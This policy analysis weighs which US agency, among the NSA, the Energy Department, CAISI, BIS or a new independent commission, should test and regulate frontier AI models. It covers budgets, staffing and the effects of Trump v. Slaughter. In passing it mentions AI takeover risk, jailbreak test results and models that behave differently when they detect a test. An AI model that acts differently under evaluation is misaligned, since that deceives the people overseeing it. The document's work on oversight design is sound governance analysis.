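Security agencies have a clear advantage in designing and grading certain tests. An NSA analyst, for example, can compare a model's hacking methods with those foreign services use. A civilian agency could not easily learn to do this from a manual, because much of the knowledge comes from years of classified work.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that some risks are hard for anyone but the government to measure, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. But he called CAISI, not the NSA, "essential for this testing". If CAISI's testers have the necessary clearances, they can run tests using questions written by a weapons laboratory and send the answers back for grading. The need for secret knowledge is therefore a good reason to involve security agencies, but a weaker reason to put them in charge.

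Britain already combines the two kinds of expertise. Its AI Security Institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute's interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic-intelligence agency, according to Transformer. The institute has no direct regulatory powers. Its experience supports close cooperation between testers and intelligence officials, but provides little evidence on whether an intelligence agency should control releases.

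Secrecy also makes it harder to fix a model. American clearances generally require citizenship, and many of the engineers who would fix it are foreign. The NSA might be able to tell a developer only that its model failed, not which question it answered too well. Engineers would then have to block a whole subject, including harmless requests, or guess at the problem. The Energy Department could face the same difficulty in writing the formal reports that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires.

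Other developers would learn even less, and the public might not learn that a review had happened. The Kill Switch Act would exempt developers' nonpublic submissions from disclosure under freedom-of-information laws, although the Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress. A security agency could publish its general criteria and the number of models it had delayed without revealing test questions, and none of the three bills depends on keeping these criteria and counts secret.

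### An intelligence agency as judge of commercial products

If the NSA found a hidden weakness in a model used by foreign governments and companies, it would have a reason to exploit the weakness for spying instead of reporting it. This worry has a precedent. In 2013 NIST advised people to stop using a random-number generator it had standardised, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into it.

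A hospital in Lyon that worries about losing access to American models might also object to an intelligence agency examining them before release. Keeping the review at CAISI would reduce this concern but not remove it, because CAISI already works with the NSA. Congress could reduce it further by requiring reviewers to report every flaw they find to the developer and barring them from using their access for anything else, though outsiders would struggle to verify that the NSA complied.

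Gottheimer argues that his bill is meant to make sure the country "can safely deploy AI, and win the race the right way", not to stop innovation. Security officials may give more weight to winning the race. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An agency focused mainly on China could approve a model quickly because the military needs it, so moving oversight away from Commerce and its trade mission would not necessarily make it stricter.

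The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, also buys AI and has quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Gold reported in August that a federal court had ruled against the department's supply-chain designation of the company, while a related case was still pending. A developer in a similar dispute could reasonably doubt that an NSA review of its next product was purely technical, even if the reviewers ignored the dispute.

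Military experts would also leave many ordinary harms unexamined. The NSA's review would concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, so it would not catch a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or encourages a teenager to hurt himself. Hawley and Blumenthal's programme is broader. The Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) lists civil liberties and labour protections among its concerns. But the Energy Department's weapons scientists have no special expertise in predicting how a model will affect wages, and the bill provides no money to hire people who have it.

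The Kill Switch Act covers more civilian accidents, because its test of ten deaths or $100 million in damage applies whatever the cause. A hospital AI system that silently changed drug doses could meet it, but by then patients would already have died. To prevent such an accident, a regulator would need to examine the system earlier and ask medical questions that no intelligence agency is equipped to answer.

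Congress could limit the NSA's role in AI regulation to its areas of expertise. The agency would give a civilian regulator written findings on a few questions, such as whether a model can break into well-defended networks. The regulator would weigh that danger against the model's benefits and decide whether to allow its release. The Energy Department could provide similar findings on nuclear weapons risks. The regulator would have to accept some findings it could not fully explain in public, but a developer could at least challenge the decision before an official with no espionage duties.

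## The case for a new independent agency

A civilian regulator could use technical findings from the NSA and the Energy Department, but no existing civilian body is an obvious choice for the role. CAISI cannot compel anyone, BIS's power covers only exports, and the FTC cannot review a model before release. Supporters of a new agency want one body that has technical skill and binding power and is independent of both the industry and the President.

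In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an AI regulator like those for nuclear energy and airplanes, Hindustan Times reported. Of those two regulators, only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is an independent agency, led by five commissioners. The Federal Aviation Administration is part of the Transportation Department and has a single head.

### Designs for the agency

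Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an early proposal for an independent oversight body, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, in September 2023. Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have had to register with the body and obtain a licence. Licence holders would have had to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could have audited licence applicants, and its staff would have been subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework did not specify who would lead or fund the body, or how a company could appeal. Two years later, the senators introduced their Energy Department testing bill, which postpones the choice of a permanent regulator.

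ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, filled in more of the design. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would take the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, out of the Commerce Department and make it a regulator. The President would nominate its commissioners, the Senate would confirm them for staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of seats. Fees from the regulated companies could pay for it. The agency would issue three licences:

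- a training licence for models above 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act;
- a compute licence for data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second;
- an application licence for anyone building a product on a licensed model, with automatic approval for products much like existing ones.

The compute threshold is very low. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips would exceed it, and a data centre of that size would need more than three years at full speed to train a model that required a licence. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal set its threshold a thousand times higher. ControlAI would also forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Engineers at some leading laboratories already report that AI writes most of the code for the next generation of models, so the agency would start by banning a common practice. Congress could adopt ControlAI's structure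 without those rules.

A separate board of experts would set the licensing thresholds and could order a dangerous model shut down. ControlAI does not explain how the board would relate to the commissioners or how a company could appeal. A company could probably sue under ordinary administrative law, but it might lose months of sales before a court ruled.

Rasser argues from the June shutdown rather than from the risk of extinction. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with adequate resources, safeguards against capture, and emergency powers written for AI, so that officials have options between ignoring a flaw and taking a model offline. Every developer whose model raised comparable security questions would go through the same process. He also wants a path towards mutual recognition with allies, so that a British review, for example, might count in Washington. One of his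 unanswered questions about June is whether Anthropic had sufficient recourse, which suggests that the agency should offer a clear way to challenge its decisions. His plan is for evaluating models and fixing problems, while ControlAI's is for deciding who may train a model.

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a five-member commission that could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules after public comment and impose civil penalties. Courts would review both the rules and the penalties. The commission could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, "probably" with court review as well. Sunstein is undecided about whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

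The administration considered a version with a larger role for industry. In July, Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises stockbrokers under the SEC. Such a regulator could hire quickly and pay market salaries, but it would be closer to the industry than any of the other designs. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan at the time of the report, and the accord that companies signed in September relied on their own auditors instead.

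### How Congress made agencies independent

In law, an independent agency is one whose leaders the President cannot remove for political reasons, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, belongs to no department but is not independent, because the President can dismiss its administrator at will.

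Congress usually combined that protection with a commission whose members serve fixed terms that end in different years. Suppose five AI commissioners served five-year terms, with one term ending each year. A new president who could not fire any of them would have to wait until the third year to appoint a majority.

Some agencies also have their own source of funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), for example, gets its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress for money each year, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024.

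### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Protection from removal was central to the independent-agency model, and the Supreme Court has now mostly abolished it. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, on the grounds that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

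Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, so the President must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. He identified three of the FTC's activities as executive: making binding rules, ruling on its own cases against companies, and suing on behalf of the United States. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal. An AI commission that wrote standards and fined developers would exercise the same kinds of power. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling almost certainly also invalidates the removal protections at the federal energy and product-safety commissions.

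In a separate ruling the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection because of the central bank's distinct history. An AI regulator would have no comparable history. Sunstein thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make his commission independent.

Congress may have more freedom to shield an agency from presidential control if the agency only investigates and informs, because the Supreme Court has noted that such work can count as assistance to Congress rather than executive power. Congress could therefore try to protect the body that tests AI models and leave enforcement to an agency under the President. The protection would be safest for a laboratory that tested models developers submitted voluntarily and reported the results to Congress. It would become doubtful if the laboratory could force a developer to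 hand over its weights, or if a failing score automatically blocked a release, because the Court treats carrying out "a congressional mandate against private parties" as executive power.

Congress could also write the removal protection into law anyway and let the courts decide. But when the Supreme Court finds such a protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out only that provision and leaves the rest of the statute in force. The commission would then answer to the President but keep the licensing power that Congress gave it because it was independent. To avoid that, Congress could provide that the licensing power ends if the courts strike down the protection.

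Other safeguards survive. The table draws partly on the options for Congress in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

| Safeguard | After *Slaughter* | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only for cause | Probably invalid for anyone who makes or enforces binding rules | The President can fire a commissioner over a single decision |
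| Fixed, staggered terms | Lawful | The President can end a term early |
| Senate confirmation | Lawful | The Senate can reject a nominee but cannot prevent a dismissal |
| Quorum or supermajority vote | Apparently lawful | Empty seats or a split vote can stop all enforcement |
| Funding from fees | Not at issue in the ruling | The agency's head can decline to spend the money |
| Public comment, written reasons and court review | Lawful | They slow urgent decisions |

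These safeguards do more to stop a president from misusing an AI agency than to make him use it. National Law Review notes that after the dismissals the FTC had two commissioners, both from the President's party. A rule requiring three votes, including one from the other party, would prevent two such commissioners from punishing a developer for political reasons. But it would also let a president who opposed regulation stop the agency from acting by leaving seats vacant. That risk is immediate, because Trump would nominate the first commissioners and has dismissed the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

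A separate agency would still be outside the Commerce Secretary's control and free of his duty to promote trade, but it would offer much less protection from the White House. Trump could give an AI commission the same kind of instruction he reportedly gave Lutnick in June. But three commissioners would have to agree, and dismissing those who refused would be more public than calling a cabinet secretary. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to respect the commissioners' terms. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it would hurt the president politically.

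### Objections to a single agency

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years. But Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. No agency created in 2027 would be ready that soon.

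The time it takes to set up an agency is also a reason to start now. Winter and Bullock warn that governments that begin building only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Congress created the CFPB in July 2010, and it opened a year later, largely by taking over staff and powers from existing regulators. An AI agency could similarly take over CAISI's testers, but it would have few experienced enforcement officials to inherit.

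Another objection is that one powerful agency gives lobbyists a single target. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball expects pressure from anti-AI groups as well as from the industry, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over such a fundamental technology. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to build expertise but avoid new regulatory machinery that could, for instance, entrench a few companies.

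Rasser, who thinks the existing system is already open to capture, would compare the agency with what happened in June rather than with an ideal regulator. A commission that had to publish its evidence and votes would at least leave a record. Its funding would need careful design, though. ControlAI cites the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model, but the FDA renegotiates its drug fees with industry every five years and agrees to targets for review speed as part of the deal. If the new agency did the same, each of the roughly five frontier developers would have considerable influence in the talks. Congress could reduce that influence by fixing the fee formula in law.

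The Supreme Court argued that agencies independent of the President often become more subservient to Congress. This is a drawback because a developer with allies on the relevant committee might gain influence over the agency as the White House lost it.

How much a new agency would duplicate the work of existing regulators depends largely on how broadly Congress defines its remit. Under ControlAI's application licence, a company selling software that reads X-rays might need approval from both the AI regulator and the FDA. Ball doubts that one licensing body could handle the full range of risks from a general-purpose technology.

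An agency limited to the largest developers would avoid much of that overlap. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten such firms in the United States and propose identifying them by features such as annual spending on AI research. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less compute than the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A rule based on spending would have covered OpenAI regardless of the model's size. Such a rule could miss a cheap but dangerous model from a new company, so the agency would also need a way to extend its rules to a smaller developer.

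The agency might also be too cautious. It would be blamed if a model it approved caused a disaster, but few people would notice if delaying a model kept researchers from discovering a medicine. Winter and Bullock cite nuclear power as a warning, arguing that excessive regulation kept it from being competitive and that air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. They also think an unprepared government is more likely to regulate harshly in a crisis, so not creating an agency would not necessarily protect useful products.

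Congress can influence the agency's incentives. Sunstein suggests requiring it to weigh costs against benefits when making rules. Congress could also copy the American AI Security Act's rule that a developer may release its model if the review runs late. An agency with inspection and emergency powers but no general licensing power would block fewer products, although it could not recall an open-weight model after release.

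### Starting inside an existing office

The delay would do less harm if an existing office began the work and became a separate agency later. The CFPB started this way. The Treasury set it up and, within limits set by Congress, chose the date when other regulators' powers would move to it. But the bureau opened without a confirmed director and did not use some of its new powers over non-bank lenders until January 2012. An AI agency could stall similarly if the Senate did not confirm its leaders.

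Congress could start the AI agency as an office in the Commerce Department, with its own budget and a legal right to use CAISI's testers. The office could begin with duties that already have support in both parties. Wiblin suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections might win the supermajorities needed to override a veto. The office would add inspections and penalties as it hired people who could carry them out. On a fixed date, perhaps two years after the law passed, it would separate from the department and keep its staff, records and testing contracts.

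Congress should write that date into the original law. If separation required another vote, the department and its oversight committees could try to keep control of the office, and a president could veto the bill. Congress separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, but only after the commission had done both jobs for two decades. A fixed date could force the office to separate before it was ready, so the law might allow one short extension, with reasons given to Congress.

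Under some proposals, the government would build expertise before choosing a regulator. Winter and Bullock would spend heavily on government capacity and hold back detailed rules until the evidence justified them. This keeps more options open, but officials who found a serious danger would still need legal power to act on it. ControlAI itself accepts that Congress might leave the institute in Commerce or move it to another civilian department. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies because rules protecting Americans from surveillance would complicate those agencies' dealings with American companies.

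*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts to define the government's role. Baird compares it with the inquiries after the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. It might produce a design that both parties could defend, but the 9/11 Commission took about 20 months to report. A commission created in January 2027 and working at that pace would finish in September 2028, leaving the new Congress only a few months to act. Baird would require some measures immediately, including independent reviewers inside the companies.

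## Which agency has the staff, money and access

Existing agencies will have to examine the models until Congress names a regulator, and probably for a while afterwards. The table compares their capacity; "Not established" does not mean zero. The budget figures draw on NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* for CAISI, Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) for BIS, and the Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* for the Energy Department.

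| | CAISI | BIS | NSA | Energy Department laboratories | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $15 million in fiscal 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | $235 million in 2026; $450 million requested for 2027 | Classified | $1.2 billion requested for one AI research programme in 2027; testing budget not established | Not established |
| Staff on AI | Total not established; 34 more posts requested | Not established; 585 posts of all kinds in 2024 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
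| Model testing | Frontier models since 2024 | Relies on CAISI | Classified cyber benchmark | Nuclear-risk tests with Anthropic | Not established |
| Computing power | Not established | Not established | Not established | Some of the government's largest supercomputers | Not established |
| Clearances | Number of cleared testers not established | Can use classified evidence | Routine | Routine for weapons work | Not established |
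| Inspection and penalties | None | Subpoenas, searches and fines under export law | None over releases | None over releases | None over releases |

The Energy Department's $1.2 billion is for the Genesis Mission, which would link the national laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and data for scientific research. The money would improve the laboratories' equipment but is not budgeted for testing commercial models.

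### CAISI's budget and results

Congress appropriated up to $10 million of CAISI's $15 million for 2026. The other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split evenly between 2025 and 2026. Without new money, CAISI's funding would fall to about $11 million in 2027, the base figure in NIST's budget.

The administration has asked Congress for $16 million on top of that base. The money would pay for 34 posts, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking, though NIST budgets for only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. Before the June halt to CAISI's public reports, NIST planned to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

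Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million in funding, almost six times as much as CAISI, and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. Developers choose what to list, and CAISI may have reported some findings only to other officials. But neither institute has direct regulatory powers, so the difference in listed findings is probably due partly to money.

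CAISI's tests have found serious problems in AI systems. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. It had also found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within a business day. These results are good evidence that the team is skilled, but they do not show that it could examine every major release by a deadline.

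The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic tests and standards, and $84 million to do all the work assigned to it in the President's AI action plan. The institute calculates that CAISI would get $850 million if the United States matched Britain's spending as a share of its total budget. That comparison is of little use for planning, because the number of models to test does not depend on the size of a government's budget.

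Even the larger estimate allows less than $6 million a year for computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* assumes that an enlarged CAISI would have its own high-security computing facilities. It puts the cost at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million for setup.

### BIS has more money for investigators than for licensing

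BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, contrasted this with 38 days in 2023 in a letter the committee posted in July (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She pointed to staff losses and to reports that Kessler was holding up applications so that he could review large numbers of documents himself.

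The slowdown is real, but Warren's comparison leaves out 2024, when the average was already 60 days. Most of the increase therefore came before the Trump administration took office. BIS also notes that a 43-day government shutdown interrupted its work in 2025.

Average waiting times can leave out applications that are still undecided. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that 56 per cent of exporters reported average waits of more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and the survey could not separate exports to allies from exports to China. However, industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) show that licences to send chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, so China does not explain all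 the delay.

Companies also find the bureau harder to talk to. Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025) cited sources who said that BIS had stifled communication with industry and pushed out experts. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes less public engagement than usual through June 2026, and Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* mentions reports that licensing staff were ordered not to discuss cases informally. In November, Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) still found that Commerce was emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

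In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30 per cent of surveyed companies thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 per cent for other export-control agencies, including the Energy Department. Companies that trade with China have reason to dislike strict licensing, but that doesn't explain why they rate BIS below the other agencies that review the same exports. A bureau that avoids informal contact would struggle to supervise AI models, because testers and engineers have to discuss a flaw before anyone can fix it.

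Kessler defends the stricter approach. He told Congress that BIS used to rubber-stamp licences, even for sensitive technology. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) reports that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. However, a few cases can dominate such totals. A single settlement with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials came to $252 million.

Kessler also said that the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reported 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. For 2027 the administration wants to increase the enforcement unit from 299 posts to 669 and its budget from $122 million to $301 million.

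The part of BIS that handles licensing has grown much less, gaining one post between 2013 and 2024 for a total of 218, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). GAO, the congressional watchdog, recommended that Commerce plan its workforce over the long term. The 2027 request would add 38 engineers, but they would make licence determinations and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. BIS cannot fund AI specialists by charging applicants, because *United States Code · Title 50* forbids licence fees.

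Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the BIS License Administration Enhancement Act in June to increase the bureau's funding and give it more outside expertise. New technical advisory committees would review controls on chips, AI, robotics and weapons technology. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) reports that committee members would sign non-disclosure agreements and serve three-year terms. Commerce would also have 120 days to report on a 2025 measure against AI chip smuggling. The committees could help BIS decide which capabilities to control, but part-time advisers could not test each new model.

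A House bill deals more directly with delays. Congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026) says it would require licensing decisions within 90 days, quarterly public reports on processing times and an audit by GAO. Even if BIS always met that deadline, a decision could take three times as long as the 30-day review in the June executive order.

### How many testers a 30-day review would need

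Mandatory reviews would require many more tests than the eight reports NIST planned for 2027. If five developers each released four covered models a year, the agency would have to do 20 reviews. If each review took twelve evaluators four weeks, the total would be 960 person-weeks of work a year. Four of the twelve would work on hacking, three on biological and chemical weapons, three on loss of control and two on the model's safeguards.

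Each evaluator has about 44 working weeks a year after leave and training. Half of that time goes to building new tests, because old ones become inadequate as models improve, leaving 22 weeks for reviews. The 960 person-weeks of review work therefore require about 44 evaluators.

The low and high cases below vary the number of releases and the size of the team. The high case could arise if Congress required a review of every substantial update. All three cases use cost ratios from the Institute for Progress: $350,000 per employee, one support worker for every eight evaluators (the middle of its range), 10 per cent for overheads, then a further 18 per cent for contractors and computing.

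| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews a year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Evaluators per review | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Weeks per review | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluators needed | 15 | 44 | 117 |
| Total staff | 17 | 50 | 132 |
| Cost a year | $8 million | $23 million | $60 million |

At the same rates, CAISI's $15 million would support about 33 people. That staff could handle the low case but not the middle one, even if CAISI did nothing else. The $27 million request would cover the middle case and leave about $4 million for CAISI's other work, including writing standards and studying Chinese models.

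These costs assume that developers spread their releases evenly over the year. If all five submitted a model in the same month, the agency would need 60 evaluators at once, but the middle case provides only 44, even if everyone stopped building new tests. Congress could pay for spare staff, let the agency borrow testers from the NSA and the national laboratories, or allow an extension when several models arrive together.

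The size of the team is the least certain assumption. AI tools could shrink the team by running more of the tests automatically. But the Institute for Progress points out that evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, for example to see whether it failed because the question was flawed. Evaluating a model that behaves differently when it detects a test would take even longer.

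### A national AI laboratory

An agency with enough money may still be unable to hire. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most federal pay, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. NIST's request lists salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for the technical posts. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* cites slow hiring as another obstacle, along with rules that make officials sell their shares in AI companies.

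The Federation wants Commerce to sponsor a National AI Laboratory outside the civil service. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, run by an outside organisation under a long-term agreement with a government department, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The laboratory would evaluate models, develop the science behind AI standards and advise Commerce on whether a model's abilities warrant export controls.

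Commerce could start with a prototype employing dozens of people for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, the Federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Either would be large enough for the middle case above, and the full laboratory could also do the long-term research that attracts good scientists.

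Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up, so a laboratory that Commerce announced in January 2027 would probably open in mid-2028. The Federation also acknowledges past complaints that such centres take on work outside their original purpose and that agencies renew their contracts without properly considering alternatives. Commerce would need its own experts to judge the laboratory's work, so CAISI would also have to grow.

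### Access that money cannot buy

A larger budget, even the $100 million a year or more that Sexton wants, would not give CAISI the right to examine a model. Britain's results suggest that voluntary access can accomplish a lot while developers are willing. Congress would have to require access by law for CAISI to examine models from unwilling developers or models that a company uses only internally.

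A government agency can also lack access to a model it needs. The Institute for Progress reports that CISA still did not have Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. Neither a bigger testing budget nor the power to block releases would necessarily have given CISA access. Congress or the President could require the testing agency to arrange access for CISA whenever a model's hacking abilities threaten the networks CISA protects.

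The Energy Department's supercomputers are a smaller advantage than they appear, because a model that officials test over a network runs on the developer's computers. The government needs its own large computers mainly if it holds the model weights, for example to retrain a model and see which dangerous abilities its safeguards were hiding. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the department demand the weights. The department would then have to protect them from foreign spies, which is much of the reason for the kind of secure facilities the Federation prices at $155 million or more.

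## Political control and conflicting missions

An agency with enough testers and a legal right to examine models could still face pressure to change or withhold its conclusions. The White House might tell it what to find or when to publish. The companies it oversees might win favourable treatment through lobbying, friendships or the promise of jobs. Or the agency might have another mission, such as promoting American exports, that a strict safety finding would hinder.

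An elected President is entitled to make policy, so an instruction from the White House does not always threaten the agency's judgement. If the agency makes the technical finding that a model can break into a defended network, the President can still make the political decision to allow its release because hospitals could use it to find weaknesses in their own networks. The agency loses its technical judgement when officials who want a particular political decision change, delay or suppress the technical finding.

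### The White House and CAISI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher formerly at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing his onboarding and quotes no reason beyond the department's wish to go in a different direction. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026) wrote that Burns had been "ousted just four days into his tenure". According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic.

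As director, Burns would have been testing models from Anthropic, his former employer, which is a reasonable ground for caution. But Commerce did not give that reason, and it could have kept him on and barred him from decisions about the company. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, which makes a political motive more likely.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the outset that his appointment was interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In April, however, the department's spokesman had announced him as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been CAISI's acting head since Fall's resignation.

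In May, the White House had CAISI delete NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that Lutnick had made it the industry's main point of contact in the government. Gold's sources say the White House thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. This is plausible, because the order of 2 June gave the leading roles to other agencies. The deletion looks more like the result of a dispute over who was in charge than an attempt to hide a test result, and CAISI carried on testing.

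Gold reports no specific reason for the White House's limits on CAISI's public statements and interagency meetings, though a White House official said the President's team was working together to balance innovation and security. The limits cannot have been complete, since Fall took part in the June talks with Anthropic.

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, halted CAISI's public assessments in June, according to the Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. They tied the pause to the new executive order, and it came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) also objected, asking the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American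 businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems.

The halt had at least one exception. On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models that the testers did not name. An administration worried about hackers has less reason to protect information about a Chinese company's model, but the exception also suited the administration's message that America is ahead. Khanna complained that CAISI had meanwhile stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

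By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a White House official who blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the move, and a Commerce official who said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If so, the White House helped run CAISI from about the time that Burns lost the job.

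In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

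The defenders have a point, because CAISI had little influence on the June shutdown when it was further from the President's advisers. But the accounts of 2026 show that the White House influenced who led CAISI, what it published and whom it spoke to. They do not describe anyone changing a test score, though outsiders would have trouble finding out if someone did, because so little has been published since June.

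### Commerce promotes AI exports and restricts them

When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, he said that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The Commerce Department's other work gives him reasons to think that way. In March 2026 its International Trade Administration opened a National AI Center in San Francisco to help American AI companies sell abroad (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). By July the centre was also introducing companies to federal agencies, and Commerce's chief technology officer wanted it to act as an "evaluative office" for those relationships (MeriTalk, *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*).

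If CAISI found a serious flaw in a model a month before trade staff were due to present it to a foreign government, the Commerce Secretary would have to choose between warning the buyer and closing the sale. Testing models and promoting their export conflict when a test goes badly, which is when independent judgement matters most. At other times testing can help sales, since a foreign hospital may prefer a model that the American government has tested.

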